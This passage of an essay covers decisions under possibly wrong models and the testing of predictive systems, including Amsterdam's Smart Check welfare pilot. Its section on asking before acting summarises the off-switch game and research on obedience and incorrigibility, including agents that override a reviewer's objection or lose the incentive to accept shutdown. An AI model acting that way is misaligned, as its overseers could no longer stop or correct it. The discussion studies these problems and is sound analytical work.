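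The formula follows from a set of axioms, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues intend as advice on how to choose, not as a description of how people behave. They distinguish between what a person can justify, which may leave some options unranked, and what she does when she has to choose. The main requirements, leaving out technical conditions, are these:

- If she can justify ranking one option above another, she chooses accordingly.
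- If she can't justify ranking an uncertain option at least as high as a certain payoff, she takes the certain payoff.
- If every listed model implies that two options will give the same result, she treats them as equally good.
- If a certain payoff is better than an option's average payoff under any listed model, she prefers the certain payoff to that option.
- If she ranks one option above another when she combines each in the same proportion with a certain payoff, changing that payoff doesn't reverse the ranking.

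At λ = 200, A is worth 7.1 under the 2% model, 2.8 under the 5% model and 1.4 under the 6% model. The models disagree about whether A beats B, so she can't justify A, and the second requirement leads her to choose B. At λ = 500, A is worth more than 2 under all three models, so she can justify A and chooses it.

The last requirement is weaker than the usual one, which says that combining two options with the same third option never changes how they rank, whether or not the third option's outcome is certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved that the usual requirement would allow only the plain worst-case rule, which doesn't account for the fear that all the models are wrong.

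λ is an inverse measure of that fear, so a lower λ means a more fearful decision-maker. Even a fearful one still uses the models. If all of them make one event at least as likely as another, she is willing to bet on that event when both bets have the same prizes. Her fear affects choices like the one between A and B, where a mistake about a rare event costs much more than the usual gain.

### Is this too cautious?

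Watson and Holmes criticise the plain worst-case rule for "extreme pessimism", because it assumes that every choice will lead to the worst possible outcome, whatever the evidence suggests. The penalised version can also be too cautious. At λ = 50, the decision-maker treats A as if it had a 32% chance of loss. If the model's 5% came from 50 losses in 1,000 cases, nothing in the data would support 32%. If 5% was correct, choosing B a thousand times would forgo 2,500.

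One reply is that λ can be set higher. At λ = 500, the decision-maker allows for modest errors and still chooses A. The criterion also doesn't automatically favour inaction. B is safe only because its payoff is certain, and the result of leaving a patient untreated rarely is. If waiting could lose 100 and treating could lose 10, someone who planned for the worst would treat the patient.

Ignoring the possibility of error can also lead to lasting losses. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives the example of a gambler who can bet on a coin toss or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out gives 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the gambler considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%. Because 40% fits the tosses better, he becomes nearly certain of it and bets on tails. He loses an average of 0.2 per toss indefinitely, when he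 could have avoided the loss by staying out.

Adding models to the list also makes the decision-maker more cautious. If λ stays fixed, a longer list can only lower the value of an uncertain option or leave it unchanged, because the opponent can use more models without penalty. This seems perverse when an agency commissions a new model to reduce the risk that it has missed something. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that λ could rise as the list grows. That would fix the criterion in principle, but the agency would have to choose another number.

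### Who sets λ?

There is no agreed way to set λ. In the example, the choice flips at a λ of 145, and an office has no obvious reason to prefer 200 to 100. The choice also depends on how distance is measured. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe an alternative measure under which the variance formula is exact for options like A and the choice flips at about 115. Two people who both set λ at 130 but use different measures could therefore reach opposite decisions. Watson and Holmes consider it an open problem how far from the model a decision-maker should look.

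Lanzani proposes learning λ from experience. The fear that the listed models are all wrong should fade if they have explained past results well and grow if they keep failing. His rule sets 1/λ equal to the models' average misfit per observation divided by a constant, c. (He writes λ for what is 1/λ here.) The misfit compares the best listed model with the best description of the data from a much wider set.

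In the coin example, the average misfit settles at about 0.081. With c at 0.1, λ settles at about 1.2 and the bet on tails looks worth −0.19, so the gambler doesn't bet. He avoids the loss but never discovers that betting on heads would gain 0.2. With c at 0.5, λ settles at about 6 and the bet on tails still looks worth 0.12, so he keeps betting on tails and losing.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, some value of c gives long-run results almost as good as the best guaranteed payoff when the models are wrong, and almost as good as the best action when one of them is right. Rules that react much more strongly or weakly to misfit fall short of at least one of these standards in some decisions. This improves on choosing λ arbitrarily, but someone still has to choose c, because the right value varies from one decision to another. The conditions also require that the same listed model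 fits best whatever action people take, which excludes many of the feedback problems described earlier.

Adjusting caution to how well the models fit can also lead to cycles. Lanzani describes a central bank that begins with a cautious policy, whose results its models explain well. The bank becomes less worried that its models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy, whose results they explain badly. The worry returns, and the bank goes back to the cautious policy. The earlier good fit showed only that the models worked for the cautious policy.

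Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2025), in *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment*, avoid λ altogether by calculating an upper limit on the probability that a proposed decision will turn out not to be the best one. Their example is a storm that will either miss a region or devastate it. A forecast of the average damage might lead planners to prepare for a moderate storm, which suits neither outcome. Their method instead uses past cases to estimate how often a particular plan would be best.

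The limit holds even if the prediction model is wrong, which is a major advantage. But it assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it would fail if the population changed. It also holds only on average over cases. And the probability of being wrong doesn't reflect the size of the loss. A turns out worse than B in 5% of cases whether its occasional loss is 100 or 1,000, but its average payoff is 4.5 with the smaller loss and −40.5 with the larger one.

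### Outcomes that no model contains

Suppose A could lose 1,000, but every listed model gives that outcome a probability of zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for any alternative that gives it a positive probability, so the opponent never chooses such an alternative. Lowering λ doesn't help, because even as λ approaches zero and the decision-maker becomes as fearful as the formula allows, A's value approaches −100, not −1,000.

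The criterion misses dangers that no listed model includes because it requires two options to count as equally good if every listed model implies the same result for both. Two versions of A, one with a hidden chance of disaster and one without, have the same results under every listed model, so the decision-maker has to treat them as equal. A criterion meant to guard against wrong models therefore gives no protection against the "Big Surprise" that Thompson and Smith warn about.

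Adding the missing outcome to a model with a small probability makes the decision depend on a number that nobody can estimate. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000, A's average payoff falls only from 4.5 to 4.4, but at λ = 200 its penalised value falls from 2.8 to −0.2, and the choice changes from A to B. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, its penalised value would be about 2.5, and A would again be the better choice.

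The break-even check is more useful here because it doesn't require anyone to supply the probability. It shows that the omitted disaster would change the result of the ordinary comparison of averages once its probability reached about 1 in 400, and people can then discuss whether that's plausible. But they still have to think of the disaster first, because no formula can identify it. Claimants, nurses and others who see individual cases may know about outcomes the developers never considered.

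### Asking before acting

Under all these rules, the decision-maker chooses only between acting and not acting on what she already believes. Often she could also ask someone or wait for more information. If she can ask, the same calculation should include the value of asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot doesn't know whether its action would be good for the person, but the person does. If U is the value of the action, acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person allows the action only when it's good. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative if the delay does no harm and the person makes no mistakes.

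Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a gain of 10 and 0.4 to a loss of 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Asking an informed person first subtracts 1 but avoids the loss, so its expected value is 6 − 1 = 5. The agent should ask whenever its probability of a gain is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the answer is so unlikely to change the decision that asking isn't worthwhile.

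Suppose those probabilities are right but the agent wrongly assigns the gain a probability of 0.99. It expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from asking, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 on average, 3 less than asking. The agent's overconfidence makes it skip the question that could have revealed its mistake. Uncertainty therefore protects people in the off-switch game only if it covers the things the agent may be wrong about.

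Asking can be worthwhile even if the person sometimes answers wrongly. If they judge 80% of good and bad actions correctly, the value of asking falls to 3, which is still more than the value of acting at once. The two options are equally good at 70% accuracy. Real reviewers miss many errors, as an earlier section described, so their accuracy is worth measuring. Delay can also remove the advantage of asking. If the gain shrank from 10 to 5 while the agent waited for an answer, asking an infallible person would be worth only 2, no more than acting immediately.

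A wrong model can lead an agent to go ahead even after someone has objected. Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time tells the agent to stop. If the agent started with the correct probability of 60% that its action would be beneficial, Bayes' rule would reduce it to about 14%, and the agent would stop. If it started with 99%, the same objection would reduce it only to about 92%. The agent would conclude that the reviewer was probably mistaken and go ahead, with an average loss of about 7.

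*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in robots that infer what a person wants from her orders. Since people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by occasionally disobeying. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about may mistake a sensible order for an error and do worse than one that simply obeys. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience.

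*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which programming errors remove a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The robot is supposed to obey because the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. If its programmers have made a mistake in how the robot represents value, the command may give it no relevant information, and it then has no reason to stop. Carey argues for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module people have checked works correctly, rather than the whole model.

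A benefits office can automatically pause a suspension when a family objects, whatever the family's risk score. Some ineligible families would object just to keep their payments longer, so the office would lose some money. How long the pause should last depends on that cost and on how quickly staff can check the claim. But if the office uses the score to choose which objections lead to a pause, the families the model is most confidently wrong about will be the least likely to get one.

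### Steps that can be undone

Sometimes the decision-maker can't ask, because nobody knows the answer yet. They can then look for a version of the action that is easier to reverse. Suppose the office could carry out A more slowly, keep better records and repair most of the damage when something goes wrong. This version gains 5 instead of 10, but it loses 20 instead of 100.

If the chance of loss is p, the reversible version is worth 5 − 25p. At the model's estimate of 5%, that is 3.75, slightly less than A's 4.5. But the reversible version is worth more than A when p is above 5.9%, and more than B when p is below 12%. The following table compares the three options under each rule. The worst-case and regret rules use models that put p at 2%, 5% and 10%.

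| Rule | A | B | Reversible version of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff at 5% | 4.5 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Worst value over the three models | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Penalised value at λ = 50 | −6.9 | 2 | 3.4 |

The reversible version ranks first under every rule that allows for a wrong model, so people who disagree about λ, or about regret and worst cases, could still agree on it. If the model is right, it gains 0.75 less per case than A. The ranking would change if the reversible version gained only 2, because it would then be worse than B however small the chance of loss was.

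Reversible steps also let the office learn how often A would fail, which it could not learn by choosing B. If the office used the reversible version for 1,000 cases and only 20 went wrong, it could reasonably switch to A and gain about 7.8 per case instead of 4.5. If 200 went wrong, it could stop after breaking even, whereas A would have lost 12,000. This works only if the office can see the failures, so it may not work for self-fulfilling predictions.

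People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. HMRC could backdate child benefit, but the money arrived too late for a parent who had already missed a rent payment. A court can release a defendant it wrongly jailed, but it can't give back the weeks he spent in jail, and he may not get back the job he lost. The loss of 20 in the example should include harms like these, and the people who suffer them can usually estimate them better than the office can.

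Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A doctor who delays antibiotics until a test confirms sepsis may lose the chance to save the patient, while an unnecessary first dose usually does much less harm. Starting treatment and stopping it if the test comes back negative may therefore be the more reversible choice.

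## What should be tested before a prediction is allowed to trigger action?

Starting with reversible steps limits the damage from a wrong model, but an office can find many of a model's faults before it acts. Amsterdam tried harder than most to do this with Smart Check, a machine-learned model that it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city tried the model on new applications without consequences for the applicants, corrected a bias, ran a live pilot in 2023 and then abandoned the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe the project using code and results that the city disclosed.

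The tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the action and its alternative | A prediction that has no bearing on the choice | How well the model works |
| Find out how people in the old records were treated | A low risk that people owed to treatment | Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded |
| Run the system silently on new cases | Broken data, a different population, unequal errors | How staff will respond, and whether acting helps |
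| Compute net benefit | More false alarms than the hits are worth | Differences in how much the action helps |
| Compare outcomes with and without the system | Whether people fare better | Rare or late harms, and the effect of later changes |
| Keep checking once it is in use | Harm from a removed step or a new population | Harm that nobody reports |

### Start with the choice

Developers first write down the action, what would happen otherwise, and the quantity that decides between them. *AI as an intervention* recommends working backwards from the desired patient outcome to the task the model should learn. For a treatment, the deciding quantity is usually the effect of treating, E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], and a risk score is at best a proxy for it.

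In Amsterdam, the action was to send an application to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The alternative was to let caseworkers keep choosing which applications to send. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

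A pilot can test those aims. But the model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. It didn't predict whether an investigation would spare the applicant a debt, or whether a phone call would have done as well.

Writing down the alternative also brings out objections that a more accurate model wouldn't resolve. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in 2022 that scoring everyone with Smart Check was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

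The city also had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch nationality than of Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other choices would have been defensible, but an agency should choose its measure before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever one makes the model look fair.

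### Find out how people were treated

Developers also need to know what doctors or officials did for the people in the training data, and why. They can then try "prediction under intervention", which means estimating the outcome under each available action. The target is E[Y(a)|X], the average outcome among people with characteristics X if they all received action a. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops this for heart disease, where a patient may want to know her risk if she takes a statin, improves her lifestyle, or changes nothing.

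An ordinary risk model can't tell a patient how taking a blood-pressure drug would change her risk. Sperrin and colleagues note that such models often make these drugs appear to raise risk when they actually lower it. This is probably because doctors prescribe them to people who were already in danger. One remedy is to take the drug's effect from randomised trials and fix it in the model, but this can fail at a return visit.

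Suppose a woman with a blood pressure of 140 has a 20% risk of heart disease, and a drug would cut that by a fifth, to 16%, entirely by lowering her blood pressure. She takes it, and at her next visit her blood pressure is 130. The model subtracts a fifth because she takes the drug and another fifth because her blood pressure is lower, which gives 12.8%. A doctor who offers a second drug when the risk is at least 15% would wrongly withhold it. The paper's solution is to keep entering 140, the value before treatment.

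The researchers tried several versions on the records of 4 million British patients. One that could handle many different interventions had an average gap of 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, and combining it with an ordinary prediction model for the first visit cut the gap to 0.1. This is good calibration, but it concerns the treatment that patients really had. The estimates for treatments they didn't have depend on assumptions that the same records can't confirm:

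- Nothing outside the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome in the data that supplied the drug's effect.
- The drug works as well in the new population as in the one where researchers measured it.
- The model's map of causes is right, so that every route from an intervention to the outcome passes through a recorded risk factor or has its own allowance.
- Two interventions that lower blood pressure by the same amount prevent the same amount of disease by doing so.

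Developers should publish a list of the model's assumptions with the model. A doctor who knows that one of the assumptions is false can then discount the estimates that depend on it.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so its data included only people someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. That score would correspond to a real risk of about 9% if the model was calibrated on the training data, half of the people in that data and 7% of ordinary applicants needed investigating, and the two groups differed in no other way. The city could have done this calculation before scoring any new applications.

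### Run it where nobody can see it

In a silent trial, the system makes predictions about new cases where it is meant to be used, but the people making decisions don't see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys to estimate which ones would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. On 523 kidneys from new patients, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen cut-off.

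The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. More testing on the original images would never have exposed this problem. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91.

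A silent trial can also show how many alerts staff would receive, which data are missing when the model needs them, and whether the model's accuracy is falling. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial on 1,052 admissions, with results tallied by month.

When a model is tested silently, with its flags hidden from staff, the outcomes still reflect existing care. If the model flags a patient and a nurse notices the same danger and saves him, the flag will look like a false alarm. In many offices, nobody looks again at the cases the model doesn't flag, so its misses also go uncounted. Investigating a random sample of those cases would give an estimate of how many problems the model misses.

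Amsterdam ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined those the model flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

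The developers then reweighted the training cases so that non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation counted for less, and Western ones counted for more. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, although the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The Toronto team tested their repaired model on a new set of patients before going further. As far as Lighthouse Reports describes, Amsterdam went straight from repairing its model to a live pilot. Amsterdam couldn't use the applications that had revealed the bias as an independent test of the correction.

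### Are the false alarms worth it?

With results from a silent trial, an office can calculate the model's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false ones, n the number of cases and t the threshold for acting. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the gain from a true one. At a threshold of 0.2, the fraction is a quarter, so four false alarms do as much harm as one true alarm does good.

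Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a condition.

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 80 | 200 | 0.030 |
| Act on everyone | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the staff's judgement | 60 | 40 | 0.050 |

Following the model is worth as much as finding 30 of the 1,000 people with no false alarms, which is better than acting on everyone or on nobody. The staff in this invented example do better than the model because they raise far fewer false alarms, even though they find fewer cases. An office that left them out of the comparison would adopt the model and get worse results.

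Net benefit can also show that a more accurate model is barely more useful. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint, compares ways of predicting death within 24 hours across 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. A machine-learned model had an AUC of 0.932, versus 0.902 for the National Early Warning Score, a points system that nurses already use. But at its best threshold, the new model correctly identified only 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Dropping blood pressure and temperature from the points system lost at most 1.7 correctly identified deaths per 10,000, and by the preprint's estimate, this could free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff for other care.

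The formula counts every true alarm equally, which is wrong when the action helps some people more than others. Suppose only 40 of the model's 80 true alarms are for people whom treatment can still help, and treating the other 40 does as much harm as treating a healthy person. The total is then 40 − 40 × 0.25 − 200 × 0.25 = −20, or −0.02 per case, so the office would do better with the model switched off. At least 56 of the 80 would have to be treatable for the model to break even.

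Past treatment can distort the calculation in the same way. A net benefit calculation based on the pneumonia records would count the asthma patients saved by intensive care as people who didn't need a bed, so a model would score higher for sending them home.

### Compare what happens to people

Only comparing outcomes with and without the system tests the whole process from data to action. The hospital trials described earlier show how often an accurate score makes no difference. Liu and colleagues also mention a large study that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool for choosing job programmes. The tool estimated each programme's effect, as prediction under intervention requires, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

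The simplest design randomises individuals. It works badly if a doctor who sees alerts for some patients starts to treat the rest differently, because the two groups then become more alike. Randomising whole wards or offices avoids this but needs more people, since patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If m is the number of people per ward and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people on the same ward, n patients provide only as much information as

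n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 wards of 100 patients and a correlation of just 0.02, 2,000 patients are worth about 670.

In a staggered rollout, every office eventually gets the system, but in random order. This suits an agency that has decided to adopt a system and can't install it everywhere at once. The analysis has to allow for changes over time. Suppose three offices adopt a useless system at the start of months 2, 3 and 4, while their error rates fall from 10% in month 1 to 9%, 8% and 7% for unrelated reasons. Offices average 9.3% in their months without the system and 7.7% in their months with it, so the system appears to prevent errors. Comparing offices within the same month correctly shows no difference.

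Researchers should measure harms as well as the hoped-for benefit, whatever the study design. *TRIAGE* lists alert fatigue, overloaded staff and automation bias among the harms that accuracy figures don't measure. Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If none of 1,000 people suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

### What Amsterdam's pilot showed

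In 2023, a pilot of Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register.

The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

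It's unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison impossible. The Algorithm Register may explain the discrepancy, since it describes an enforcement employee checking whether each flagged application deserved an investigation. This check doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

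The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. But 1,600 applications would have been too few to show which was more accurate unless the difference was large. If the model and the caseworkers each flagged 80 people and were right about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates would be about 15 percentage points either way.

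Chance may also explain part of the reversed bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% range for the difference would run from about 1 point in women's favour to about 5 points against them, so it would include zero. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess false alarms but finds the reversal harder to explain.

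Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 the responsible politician, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the council he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

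Stopping was reasonable even if the bias was partly luck, because the model led to more investigations without better results. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. The tests had produced useful evidence about the old practice, but the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

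### Models that change, and trials that can't happen

Hospitals often update a model or its threshold while a study is running. The simplest approach is to freeze both until the study ends. If that would take too long, researchers can test the updating procedure instead. The trial would then compare "this model, recalibrated every year" with existing care, and its result would apply to the procedure rather than to any particular version of the model.

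Some organisations can't run a trial because it may cost too much, take longer than the model stays in use, or need more cases than a small agency will ever see. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose comparing people just above and just below the threshold, as the Wisconsin dropout study did. Updating the model makes this comparison harder, because one patient's result can alter the scores of later patients. Their method calculates the score each patient would have received under every earlier version of the model, then compares patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

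In a simulated heart-disease programme with room for 30% of patients, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18% as the programme adjusted to that limit. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. A hospital can use the method only if it has kept its old models and thresholds, and if the threshold strictly determines who gets the action. The estimate also applies only to people near the threshold.

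Another fallback is off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate how a new rule would have worked. *AI as an intervention* recommends it, alongside silent trials, as preparation for an expensive randomised trial. Suppose doctors gave a drug to one in five patients of a certain kind. To estimate the result of giving it to all of them, the analyst counts each treated patient five times. Like other estimates from old records, this fails if doctors had unrecorded reasons for choosing those patients.

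If none of these methods is possible, the organisation doesn't know whether the system helps. It can still use the system for actions that do little harm when they're wrong, such as offering advice, and leave a person's existing benefits or treatment unchanged until somebody has checked the case.

### After the launch

A test result applies only to the procedure tested. HMRC's child benefit pilot included a payroll check that HMRC dropped from the rollout, so the pilot's error rate no longer applied. An agency that removes a step, lengthens a form or extends a search period should at least repeat the silent trial. If the change affects what happens to people, the agency should also repeat the comparison of outcomes.

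An office should also decide in advance when to stop the scheme. Suppose it will tolerate wrongly suspending 20% of the claims it acts on. It could suspend 100 claims, wait until it has resolved all of them, and stop if more than 30 suspensions were wrong. This rule would halt the scheme less than 1% of the time if the true error rate is 20%, and more than 97% of the time if it is 40%. The office should wait for all 100 because the cases that close first may be unusual, as they were in Britain.

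Checking results more often raises the chance of a false finding. If there is no real difference, someone who tests the accumulating results ten times, and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test, still has about a 19% chance of finding one. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. The stopping rule should use outcomes such as deaths, lost income or wrongful investigations, because harm can occur even when AUC is rising. It should also name the groups and places to count separately.

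People flagged by a model should have a chance to respond before the action takes effect. Amsterdam didn't reject applications just because the model had flagged them, but an investigation could still delay payments that applicants badly needed. Asking them a short question about the specific discrepancy would have burdened them much less. Their answers would also have given the city an early estimate of how many flags were false alarms, as long as it didn't treat silence as an admission.

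### What the rules require

Guidelines for reporting medical research cover much of this evidence, but they govern how researchers describe a study and don't require a hospital to have one. DECIDE-AI applies to early studies in which clinicians start to use a system, SPIRIT-AI to the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI to reports of their results. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, trial protocols and reports should specify the data the system needs, how people work with it, and how the team handles errors and updates the model. The AI extensions to SPIRIT and CONSORT first appeared in 2020, before the 2025 editions of the general standards.

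Device law can keep a product off the market, but it seldom requires a trial that measures patients' outcomes. In the United States, companies can get many devices onto the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation if the health professionals it advises can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its approach to some tools that offer only a single recommendation. The exemption relies on professionals to catch errors, which they often fail to do. For software that does count as a device, the FDA can approve planned updates in advance if the company specifies how it will test them.

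The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and continued monitoring after sale. The depth of the evaluation depends on the device, and clinical investigations are generally required only for implants and the highest-risk class.

Even silent trials can involve regulators. American ethics boards must decide whether the system under test is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports using results from a silent trial to prepare the safety case for DCB0160, a British National Health Service standard for organisations that introduce health software.

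Published evidence remains limited. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no peer-reviewed evidence for 7 of 36 marketed products that analyse images of the eye, though regulators may have seen unpublished data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 peer-reviewed studies of how medical AI performs after development. Few monitored a system in live use, and most of that evidence came from rich countries and from radiology.

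Welfare systems fall outside device law. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many that help decide who receives public benefits, to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act doesn't require developers to show that people fare better under the new system than under the previous practice. The Dutch register lets the public read what an agency claims about its system, but nobody has to correct the claims when a test contradicts them. Smart Check's entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.
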